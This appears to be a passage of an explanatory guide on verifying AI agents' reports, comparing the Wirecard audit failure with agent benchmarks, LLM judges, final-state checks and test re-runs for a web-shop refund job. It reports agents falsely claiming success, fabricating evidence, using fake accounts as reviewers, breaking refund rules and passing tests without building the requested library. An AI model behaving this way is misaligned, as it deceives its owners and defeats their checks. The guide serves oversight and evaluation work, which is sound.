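The revenue figures had a similar weakness. Wambach, who investigated EY's work for the German parliament, found that the only evidence for revenue from the Asian partners in the 2018 audit appeared to be balance confirmations from those partners and the trustee. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* adds that the data EY used was too coarse to check individual transactions. The cash and revenue figures seemed to corroborate each other, but the evidence for both came from the same few parties.

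Asking OCBC directly would probably have exposed the problem. The bank later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee (The Irish Times, 2023). But even if OCBC had refused to answer on those grounds, EY would have known that it had no confirmation from the bank, and could have pressed Wirecard and the trustee to authorise one. In June 2020, the Philippine banks told EY that the paperwork it had seen was spurious and that the accounts did not exist.

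Before that, Wirecard's supervisory board had hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) states that the firm had received no account statements or bank confirmations for the escrow accounts for 2016 to 2018. Management could supply its own statement about the accounts, a representation letter headed "Escrow Accounts" that is included in the report's annexes, but not the records that would have supported it.

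Asking the company for more documents risked getting forged ones. KPMG asked to see the internal authorisation for a payment of 50 million euros that had supposedly come from one of the escrow accounts. According to The Irish Times (2022), police found evidence that in early 2020 Wirecard's former top accountant forged documents linked to that payment, and that these then went to KPMG and EY. He denied any part in the wider fraud. An agent asked for a missing log can also fabricate one, so the owner should take the log from storage where the agent could not have written it after the fact.

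EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving parties around the world, and argued that even the most robust audit might have missed it. Nothing suggests that the bank, OCBC, was part of the scheme, and this defence would be stronger if it had been. Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits, and took action against the firm and five auditors. The court in the Munich criminal trial plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reports that nobody at the trial disputes that there was a fraud, only who committed it. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies all the charges. The insolvency administrator has found no trace of the money, which dpa-AFX puts at 1.7 billion euros.

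### A ranking for agent work

The auditing standards compare kinds of evidence in pairs and do not put them in a single order. Turning them into one for agents takes some judgement, especially in the middle:

| Rank | Evidence about an agent's work | Closest counterpart in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record that the owner reads directly in an outside system, where the agent can't create the entry except by doing the task | A bank's reply, straight to the auditor |
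| 2 | A check that the owner repeats, or that runs on a machine the agent can't alter | Re-performance: the auditor carries out the company's procedure again |
| 3 | A record that the harness keeps where the agent can't change it | Company records under effective controls |
| 4 | Outside material that the agent passes on | A bank statement that the company forwards |
| 5 | Files that the agent made or could have edited | An internal document without good controls |
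| 6 | The agent's own statement | Management's signed letter |

The order of ranks 1 and 2 depends on the claim. A payment leaves a record with someone else, so checking that record is the natural choice. Running code again is a better test of whether it works than any record of an earlier run.

Applied to the web-shop report, the ranking shows how little the agent supplied and how much better the owner could do:

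| Claim in the report | What the agent supplied | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It fixed the rounding bug | A statement (rank 6) | The refunds that used to come out wrong, calculated again with the new code (rank 2) |
| All 214 tests pass | A statement (rank 6) | A CI run with tests and settings the agent can't change (rank 2) |
| 40 refunds went out | A statement (rank 6) | The provider's list of refunds (rank 1) |
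| The refunds page shows the correct totals | A screenshot (rank 5) | The owner opens the page and compares it with totals from the provider's list (ranks 1 and 2) |
| A card-network rule allows refunds this late | A citation (rank 6 until someone follows it) | The rule on the network's own site (rank 1) |
| It read every complaint about refunds | A statement (rank 6) | The tool results in the harness's copy of the transcript (rank 3) |
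| The shop should change its refund policy | A judgement | No record can settle it, but the owner can check the facts behind it |

Five of the seven claims came with evidence of the lowest rank. For most of them, the owner can get better evidence by logging in or running a test. For the claim about the complaints, however, the owner can't get evidence above rank 3, because no outside party saw the agent read anything. The reliability of that evidence depends on how well the harness protects its records.

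The trustee's letters show how the table can mislead, because an auditor who looked only at the letterhead would have put them at rank 1. Before giving any evidence that rank, the owner should ask who could have produced it without the task being done. Hardly anyone could have done so with the provider's list of refunds, but the agent is among those who could have faked a message it forwards from "the provider's support team".

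### Reliable evidence for a different claim

Even a rank 1 record may not show whether the agent finished its task. The PCAOB notes in its guidance on external evidence that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, and vice versa. For example, the provider's total payout for the day is very reliable, but it can't show whether each customer received the right amount. The agent's spreadsheet lists customers, orders and refunds, but it is less reliable because the agent could have entered anything in it.

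AS 1105 therefore breaks a company's accounts into separate assertions, three of which matter most for the refunds. Existence means that the recorded transactions happened. Completeness means that nothing is missing from the record. Valuation, which for the refunds is just accuracy, means that the amounts are right.

Checks for existence and completeness run in opposite directions. To test existence, the owner starts from the agent's list and looks for each refund in the provider's records. To test completeness, the owner starts from the customers who were owed money and looks for a payment to each.

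Suppose the agent paid one customer twice and another not at all. The provider's list has 40 entries and includes every refund in the agent's report, so the existence check passes. The completeness check finds payments to only 39 of the 40 customers. If one of those 39 payments is also a cent short, neither check detects it, and the owner has to recalculate the amounts from the original orders. All three checks use the provider's records, so the source is equally reliable in each.

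The completeness check also depends on a trustworthy list of who was owed money. The agent had access to the shop's database and could have marked a difficult refund as settled or deleted it. AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete before they rely on it. The owner can more easily protect the list by saving a copy before the agent starts.

A transcript can show that the agent opened 90 complaints, but the owner still has to check the complaints system to find out whether there were 90 or 130.

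### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Agents are easier to check than companies in some ways. Auditors usually test a sample, because a large company has too many transactions to examine. AS 1105 allows them to test everything when there are only a few large items or when software can do the work, and 40 refunds are few enough to compare one by one. A harness can also log every document an agent opens, a record no auditor gets for a finance director. And the owner can decide before the job which tests, logs and accounts the agent may change, while an auditor usually arrives after the company has set up its systems.

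Agents' falsehoods also tend to be simpler. Wirecard's auditors faced people who fabricated documents to withstand questions. The overclaims described earlier contradicted transcripts that the agents had left intact, and a single lookup can often expose such a claim. But more than a third of the sampled coding reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and under AS 1105 auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher. An owner therefore needs to make simple checks on nearly every job, and can save more probing checks for work where a mistake would be serious.

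Other differences favour the auditor. In many countries the law entitles auditors to see a company's books and get explanations from its managers, and people who lie to them can go to prison. This gives a human's statement some weight that an agent's lacks. That weight is easy to overrate, since the threat of prison did not stop the trustee from issuing 13 letters over two years. The owner, however, has more control over access and can revoke an agent's permissions, which no auditor could do to a finance director.

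The most serious difference is that an agent may work inside the systems the owner would use to check it, whereas a company's managers rarely control the bank's mail room. The agent may be able to edit the admin page, read the owner's email or change the script that downloads the provider's records. It can also write plausible text for any number of supposed witnesses with little effort, while the Wirecard scheme needed willing people at other firms. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found an agent using fake accounts as independent reviewers of its malicious code, so the owner also needs to check that a reviewer is independent. For the web shop, that means accepting a second opinion only from a person or system that the owner chose and contacted without the agent's help.

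## Checking the final state instead of reading the transcript

A final-state check tests whether the environment ended in the required condition, whatever the agent wrote. To find out whether 40 refunds went out, for example, the web-shop owner can ask the payment provider, which is quicker and safer than counting refund requests in the agent's transcript. Many benchmarks score agents this way. Because researchers also keep the agents' closing messages, they can measure how often agents falsely report that they are done.

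### How the check works

The owner has to take the first two steps before the agent starts:

1. Save the starting state. The owner exports the list of customers who are owed money, the provider's list of past refunds and the shop's records of orders, customers and prices, and stores the copies where the agent can't write.
2. Write down the required end state and what must not change. Each of the 40 orders should have one refund, for the right amount, to the card that paid. No other order should have a new refund, and prices and addresses should stay as they were.
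3. Let the agent finish, then suspend its access so that nothing changes during the check.
4. Query the shop's database and the payment provider with separate, read-only credentials.
5. Compare the results with the list from step 2 and note every difference.

Writing the requirements first matters because it is easy to fit them to the result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a paper from Microsoft and Browserbase, reports that when a language model wrote its criteria and applied them in a single step, it tailored them to what the agent had done. The researchers now have the model write the criteria from the task alone. An owner who finds 39 refunds could make the same mistake by deciding that the last customer probably wasn't owed anything.

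An owner who checks the final state with read-only credentials can't send a refund by accident. If the agent never had those credentials, the owner also avoids relying on a login or saved filter that the agent may have changed.

The comparison at the payment provider has five parts:

| Check | What the owner compares | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Count | New refunds since the saved export, against the 40 owed | The agent stopped after 37 |
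| Amounts | Each refund, against a fresh calculation from the original order | The agent used the old rounding code |
| Recipients | The order and card for each refund, against the saved list | A refund went to the wrong customer |
| Duplicates | The number of refunds for each order | A request timed out and the agent sent it again |
| Settlement | The provider's status for each refund, some days later | The customer's card account had closed and the money came back |

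Whether a refund has settled must be checked later, because a provider can accept a refund that then fails. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring error in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. The benchmark counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a delay command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed the command. This inflated agents' scores by 32.5%.

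Comparing the other records with their saved copies shows whether the agent damaged anything else. An agent that cancelled three unrelated orders could still pass every check in the table above.

### How benchmarks do it

In tau-bench and its successor, tau2-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change records in a database. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), tau-bench measures success by comparing the final database with a target state.

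AppWorld gives coding agents simulated personal apps, including email, payments and shopping, and runs test programs on the changes each agent made. When an agent stops, it can also record "success" or "fail" in a separate database, so researchers can compare its claim with the outcome without interpreting prose.

OSWorld, which has agents operate a desktop computer, checks only the final state, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026). The method also works outside databases. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated household robot and report whether they had succeeded, while a program tested the state of the simulated rooms. They too found agents that reported success when they had failed.

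Checking the final state directly can be more accurate than having a model read the transcript. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 finished computer tasks. A program that checked the application's state agreed with them on 113, and a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions agreed on 95. *OpenComputer* attributes the gap to the information available to each. In a terminal, for example, the model saw only a narrow window and had to infer the rest, while the program could query the application.

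### How often "done" is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls an agent's claim of completion a false success when the environment shows that the task failed. The study covers 9,876 tau2-bench runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 of these runs.

Advani searched the last message of each failed run for phrases claiming success, such as "has been processed", and for phrases admitting failure or handing the customer over to a human. In 616 failures (35.6%), the message contained only phrases of the first kind. In 753 (43.5%), it contained only phrases of the second kind. The other 361 messages contained both kinds or neither. A human reader agreed with the search on 91.5% of a sample of 200 clear cases.

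False successes made up between 45% and 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, so a false claim is easier to expose. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when a second party can check them. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check the state, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

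The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The AppWorld part of the study uses older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Two of the four agent designs never recorded any status other than "success", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failures, the agents had recorded 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. According to the study's appendix, the other two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about seven in ten of these claims were false.

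### What a "done" message is worth

These counts allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio of a "done" message, if we assume that agents announce every success. The probability of the message after a success is then 1, and the ratio is 1 divided by the share of failures that end with a false claim:

tau2-bench: 1 / 0.356 = 2.8

AppWorld: 1 / 0.758 = 1.3

The assumption is well supported in AppWorld. The two designs recorded "fail" 454 times, and all 454 runs had failed, so no agent recorded "fail" after finishing its task. The assumption is less certain for tau2-bench, because Advani searched only the failed runs for claims of success. If some successful runs ended without such a claim, the ratio is below 2.8. Counting the 361 unclear messages as claims of success would also lower it, to about 1.8.

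The first section used invented odds of 3 to 1 that the web-shop agent had succeeded, before the owner saw any evidence. With a ratio of 2.8, a "done" message raises the probability of success from 75% to 89%. With a ratio of 1.3, the message raises it only to about 80%. In both cases, the owner should take the message into account but keep checking.

The ratio also depends on who can contradict the agent. Under the same assumption, it is about 2.1 for the airline and retail tasks together and about 29 for telecom. The telecom figure is uncertain because it is based on only 15 cases.

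### Why transcript judges missed false successes

Many companies would like to automate this check with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's work succeeded. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on tau2-bench transcripts.

The study measures the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge gives every run a score for how likely it is to have failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the judge tends to give true successes the higher scores.

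The highest judge score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Telling the judges to check each requirement or to go through the run turn by turn did not help much. Giving them the benchmark's list of expected actions, which the agent had not seen, did not help much either. The judges rated runs with confident endings as more complete, whether or not the actions had worked.

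Advani trained much simpler classifiers, which count words and pairs of words, and they scored higher, at about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. If a company had people review the 10% of runs that the classifier scored as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half of the runs flagged by the classifier would be false alarms.

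The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. Telecom accounts for 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a program that only recognised telecom conversations would score about 0.71 on the full collection. The judges rated a smaller set that Advani had balanced across the domains. When a classifier was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.69 or lower, not far above the best judge.

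The AppWorld results need even more care, because the test compared false successes with honest failures and contained no true successes. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. The judges had to answer whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would give every run the same score and get 0.5. The 0.54 is therefore weak evidence about whether judges can detect failure. The 0.95 shows only that the classifier can distinguish failed agents that admitted failure from those that claimed success, which would not help the web-shop owner find out whether the job succeeded.

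The study has one author, appeared at a workshop and tested judges that newer models have since surpassed. Its counts of false success are more reliable than its comparison of detectors, because the counts come from the benchmarks' own checks and a simple search whose results a human reader mostly confirmed.

### When transcript judges do well

Other researchers have had better results with judges, mostly on web tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, and at least two people assessed each run. Their judge, WebJudge, lists the key requirements of a task, picks out the relevant screenshots, and decides from those and the agent's actions whether the task succeeded. It agreed with the human verdict 85.7% of the time.

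That is good but easy to overrate. On average, the agents succeeded on 39% of the tasks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have agreed with the humans 61% of the time. Many failures on a live website are also obvious, such as when an agent never finds the right page. Advani's tau2-bench test used only failures that ended with a claim of success, which are harder to recognise.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because Xue and colleagues found that false statements in it misled judges. An earlier judge, WebVoyager, reads the final answer and agreed with the humans less often. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge being misled, in which an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

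Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 web runs and tested 12 judges on them. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed had failed. Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same collection and reached 82% precision, but this version rejected many successful runs.

More recent judges have continued to improve. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge built like WebJudge on a newer model agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly passing 7 and wrongly failing 14. The Microsoft and Browserbase researchers report that their verifier passes 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge. Their verifier scores every screenshot against every requirement, so it is less likely to miss something that appeared briefly in the middle of a long run. The researchers also built the set of runs used for the comparison, so an independent test would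 be useful.

All of these methods are limited by what the judge can see. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies judges' mistakes on phone tasks. Judges reject successful runs when the screen doesn't show the change, as when the agent deletes an item from a database. They also accept failed runs when the final screen merely resembles the right one, or when the agent did only part of the task.

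*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application before it writes its checks. It publishes the share of successes and the share of failures that each method passed, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a pass:

| Method | Phone tasks (AndroidWorld) | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges from what is on the screen | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| A model writes a check without inspecting the application first | 5.0 | 3.0 |
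| VeriCUA inspects the application, then writes checks | 11.4 | 5.1 |

If the odds of success are 3 to 1 before the check, a pass with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises the probability of success to 89%, and a pass with a ratio of 11.4 raises it to 97%. VeriCUA gives no verdict in about a fifth of cases. The ratios count these as failures, but a person can decide them instead. When VeriCUA did give a verdict, it was right 95.1% of the time on the phone tasks and 88.7% of the time on the desktop tasks.

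So a judge is most useful when the environment shows the result on the screen or in a tool's reply, and the judge relies on that instead of the agent's description. The provider's list does show the result of the refunds, but the owner can check its 40 rows with a short program and doesn't need a judge.

### Checks that pass empty work or reject good work

A final-state check is reliable only if it defines the end state correctly. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them tested whether an agent had succeeded.

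The original tau-bench includes tasks that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. They make up 6% of the retail set and 38% of the airline set. The do-nothing agent therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

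The owner can guard against this by running the check before the agent starts. No refunds have gone out at that point, so a check that already passes can't show that the agent did anything. This doesn't help when the right action is to do nothing. Suppose one of the 40 customers has already received the money by bank transfer. An agent that investigated the case and withheld the refund leaves the same state as one that never reached the case. To tell them apart, the owner has to look in the transcript for the step where the agent found the transfer.

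Checks can also reject good work. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had stopped working because many of the checks looked for particular elements on live websites, which had since changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Lù and colleagues compared the coded checks of five web benchmarks with the verdicts of experts. The checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, so a fail was weak evidence that the agent had failed. One question asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed, because the check accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". A pass was fairly good evidence of success, because the experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes, a higher rate than for any of the 12 judges.

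This result seems to conflict with *OpenComputer*, where the coded check agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks. One likely reason is that a check that reads a value from an application has less wording to trip over than a check that matches an agent's answer. It also helps to write the check with care, and Zhu and colleagues recommend three rules:

- Accept every end state that a correct solution could produce.
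- Examine parts of the environment that should not have changed, as well as those that should.
- Make the required state complicated enough that an agent can't reach it by chance or with a trivial change.

The first rule would matter for the web shop if one customer was owed money for two orders. An agent could reasonably send both amounts in a single payment. The provider would then list 39 refunds, and a strict count would fail a job that paid everyone correctly. The owner could instead compare the total each customer received with the total owed.

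### Right results reached by the wrong steps

Comparing totals creates a different problem, because the totals can be correct even when the agent broke a rule to reach them. Suppose the shop requires the owner's approval for any refund above 500 euros. The shop owes one customer 600 euros, and the agent sends two refunds of 300 euros without asking the owner. The check passes because the customer received the right amount.

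Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success and looked for it in tau-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, then had GPT-5 compare each transcript with the written policy and the data the agent had seen. They checked whether the agent had followed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately and done what it told the customer it had done. They also checked whether it had respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A single violation disqualified a run.

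Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, putting it below Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on the original score.

Forbidden actions were a minority of these violations. The researchers examined all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and found that such actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 24% of Mistral-Large-3's. Much of the rest consisted of false statements, such as telling a customer about a rule that didn't exist or getting the arithmetic of a refund wrong in a message. The state check couldn't detect these errors because the database was still correct. They can still do harm, since a customer who hears a false rule may give up a claim. But the 78% is not the share of successes in which an agent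 took a forbidden action.

The figures also depend on the judge, GPT-5. The manual review confirmed about 94% of the cases it flagged but did not cover any violations it missed. The method counts a small misstatement as heavily as an unauthorised payment, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

The judge did so well here, and judges did so badly in Advani's study, probably because they had different questions to answer. Cao and colleagues asked their judge whether a sentence in the transcript matched a policy or a tool result that the judge could also read. Advani's judges had to work out from a conversation whether a database had ended in exactly the right condition. A transcript contains nearly everything needed for the first task but much less of what is needed for the second.

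Fixed rules can replace a judge for some of this, but they are rigid. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required certain steps in order caught all 50 runs in which an agent had used the wrong tool. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that had passed the outcome check. Rules work better for prohibiting specific actions, such as a refund above 500 euros without approval, than for prescribing the steps an agent should take.

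### Combining the two

The final state and the transcript answer different questions about the web shop:

| What the owner wants to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did each customer get the right amount, once? | The provider's records |
| Did anything else change? | The current records, compared with the saved copies |
| Did the agent follow the shop's rules and tell customers the truth? | The harness's copy of the transcript |
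| Was the agent right to leave a refund unpaid? | The provider's records for the missing payment, and the transcript for the reason |

The owner should check the final state first, because that settles whether customers have their money and takes the least judgement. A judge can then read the transcript and flag steps that may have broken a rule, so the owner needs to read only those. The judge should also get the results of the state check. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses a judge of this kind, instructed to prefer concrete evidence to the agent's claims. The instructions can include facts about the environment, so if an agent says it found the cheapest option, the judge can check whether there was a cheaper one.

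If the state check fails a run that the judge passes, the owner should rely on the recorded state for what was paid, but also inspect the check, since a single payment for two orders can make a correct run look incomplete. If the state check passes a run that the judge fails, the owner should read the step the judge objected to. Cao and colleagues found several flaws in tau-bench this way. In some runs, for example, the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out and passed by accident.

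## Running the tests and commands again

The owner can check the payment provider's records to confirm that 40 customers received their refunds. Those records only cover past refunds, so someone has to run the shop's repaired code to find out whether it will round the next one correctly. The agent says that it ran the code and that all 214 tests passed. The owner can repeat the run, which auditors call re-performance, and compare the results.

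### What a passing run establishes

If 214 tests pass, one version of the code gave the expected answers once, on one machine. The tests may not cover rounding, and the shop may deploy a different version. An expected answer may also be wrong, in which case the test passes only if the code gives the same wrong answer.

The web-shop owner has another reason for doubt. If the shop already had these 214 tests, and they all passed while refunds were a cent off, then the tests don't detect the bug, and passing them again can't show that it's gone.

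SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects, deals with this by giving each problem two sets of tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one set fails on the original code and passes after a correct repair. The other passes both before and after, so it catches damage to features that already worked. The owner can do the same for a refund that used to come out wrong, using a test that must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. If the test passes on both, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that the agent fixed the bug.

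### Repeating the run

1. Fix the version. Version-control software gives each saved version of the code an identifier computed from its contents. The owner asks which identifier the 214 passes belong to, and confirms that the shop will put that version into service.
2. Take a clean checkout. The owner copies that version from the shop's repository into an empty folder. This leaves behind anything that existed only in the agent's workspace, such as a settings file it never submitted.
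3. Use a machine that the agent did not prepare, and install what the code needs by following the project's own instructions.
4. Run the exact command that the agent named. Keep the complete output and the exit status, a number that a program returns when it stops. Zero conventionally means success.
5. Count the tests. A test runner can look in the wrong folder, find nothing to run and still report success. The owner should see 214 tests, and check whether the runner skipped any.
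6. Compare the result with the report.

The second run can turn out in several ways:

| Second run | Likely explanation | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| 214 tests pass | The claim is true for this version | Check that one of them covers the rounding bug |
| The runner finds 0 tests and reports success | The command points to the wrong place | Correct the command and repeat the run |
| 198 pass and none fail | The agent never submitted 16 of the tests, or it miscounted | Compare the two lists of test names |
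| 211 pass and the runner skips 3 | Those tests need something the machine lacks, such as a database | Supply it and repeat the run |
| 213 pass and 1 fails | The code has a fault, the test is unstable, or the machines differ | Repeat that test on both the new and the old code |
| The command doesn't start | The project's instructions omit something the agent installed | Add it to the instructions and start again |

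Only the top row confirms the claim, but none of the others shows that the agent lied.

### When a different result is innocent

OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. Old code can also be hard to test. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, restored old versions of three open-source projects for a study and could not keep their CI services running.

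Whoever sets up the shop's tests can prevent most of these problems:

- Pin the dependencies. The project should list the exact version of every outside library it uses. Otherwise the owner's machine may install a library released after the agent's run. A container image, which packages an operating system with its installed software, fixes even more of the setup.
- Fix the data. Tests should use a saved set of orders, not the live database, and a set date instead of today's. A test that looks for refunds "from the last 30 days" may pass this week and fail next month.
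- Record the exit status together with the output. A non-zero status may come from a failed test, a missing program or another command on the same line. A zero can also mislead, because when several commands run together, the status may describe only the last one.
- Allow for output that properly varies. Timings and the order of the tests can change from run to run, so the owner should compare test names and verdicts, not the text line by line. Some scientific calculations also need a small numerical tolerance. Refunds don't, since an error of one cent is the bug.

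A failure probably doesn't mean the agent's work is faulty if the same test also fails on the old code, or if it passes once the owner installs the library version that the agent used. A test that fails once and then passes on the same code is unstable, and the owner should note how many runs it took to pass. Rerunning a test until it passes and keeping only the last result would hide a fault that appears in one run out of five.

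### Three sources of a green result

Developers call a passing result "green". The web-shop owner might hear of one from the agent, find one in the workspace or see one on the CI service's own page. Each source rules out different problems:

| Possible problem | Agent's statement | Run in the workspace | CI run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the tests | Possible | Ruled out if the harness kept the record | Ruled out |
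| The tests ran on code that the agent didn't submit | Possible | Possible | Ruled out for the version that CI names |
| The code needs something that exists only in the workspace | Possible | Possible | Ruled out if CI starts from a clean machine |
| The agent weakened the tests or their settings | Possible | Possible | Ruled out only if CI takes both from a place the agent can't edit |
| The tests never examine the bug | Possible | Possible | Possible |

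An agent's decision to submit its work can provide no evidence that it has finished the task. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved 44% of them. The model was equally likely to submit whether or not it had solved the task, so submission had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

A CI run is more convincing, but it is independent of the agent only to the extent that someone else wrote the tests and settings. Projects often store both in the same repository as the code, where the agent may be able to edit them. In Jarmak's pipeline, the check reads its rules from the version the project has already accepted, not from the proposed change, and it fails if the rules are missing. She also ties each verdict to the versions of the code, the checker and the environment.

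An agent may have good reason to change a test, for instance when the shop has changed what the software should do. The owner can run the new code against the tests saved before the job, and separately against the agent's versions. If the results differ, the owner knows which tests to read.

### Tests that the agent wrote

Agents often write new tests as they work, but a model that does this more often doesn't necessarily solve more problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for flaws. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

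Many of these files did little testing. An assertion checks a condition and fails if the condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 prints and 5 assertions. Prints help an agent see what the code is doing, but a file containing only prints finishes successfully unless the code crashes, even if the values it displays are wrong.

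The exit statuses of these tests hardly distinguished good repairs from bad ones. On average, 19.75% of the commands that ran the new tests ended with a non-zero status on problems the agents solved, compared with 21.32% on unsolved problems. The likelihood ratio of a clean exit was therefore about 0.80 / 0.79, which is close to 1. These averages include early runs, when an agent may expect its test to fail, so the last run before submission could be more informative.

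Chen and colleagues also asked two models to write new test files and two others not to. The number of problems solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from testing, because the drop for Kimi K2 Thinking could plausibly have been as large as 6.4 percentage points. But it gives the owner little reason to trust a repair more because the agent wrote tests for it.

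*TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures how many faults such tests catch. Agents wrote complete sets of tests for 165 open-source applications, working only from written specifications. The benchmark then ran the tests on mutants, copies of an application with a deliberate fault. On average, 88% of the agents' tests were valid, meaning they passed on the correct application. But the best agent's valid tests caught only 55% of the mutants, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%.

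These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a pass. Valid tests always pass on the correct application, and the best agent's tests also passed on 45% of the faulty ones:

best agent: 1 / 0.45 = 2.2

For the four weakest agents, the ratio is below 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7. Mutants usually differ from the original in one small way, so the same tests may catch cruder faults more often.

The agents were better at building software than at testing it. Programs they wrote from the same specifications passed up to 93% of the benchmark's own tests. So an agent that writes weak tests may still write good code, and the owner may be able to make up for the weak tests by adding a few good test cases. For the web shop, the refunds that came out wrong are ideal test cases. The owner can work out the right amounts from the original orders, so that none of the expected answers comes from the agent.

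### A perfect score without the product

Tests can miss part of the job even when the agent didn't write them and can't read them. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave GitHub's Copilot coding agent a working data table written in React and asked it to rebuild the table in Angular, another framework for building web pages, as a library that developers could include in their own pages.

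The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original. The original passed all 222, so a faithful copy could too. A browser needs a page to load the library, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it.

Two versions of the agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, each did the job nine times. All 18 runs used the same task file, container image and version of the agent software. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests, and it delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests.

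In the other 12 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not see their code. In one of these runs, it ignored the tests and scored 161. In the remaining 11, it scored 221 or 222.

The researchers then inspected four parts of each library, including sorting and column resizing. In 7 of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demonstration page implemented at least one of these parts itself, and the library's version was unused or missing. In one run, the GPT-5.5 agent reported "222 passed" and described a complete set of table components, but it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

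Ma and colleagues replaced the code in the seemingly unused parts with code that did nothing, which confirmed that those parts were unused. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When the researchers did the same to a Claude run whose page did use its library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Both runs had scored 222, so a buyer could not have told from the score which library worked.

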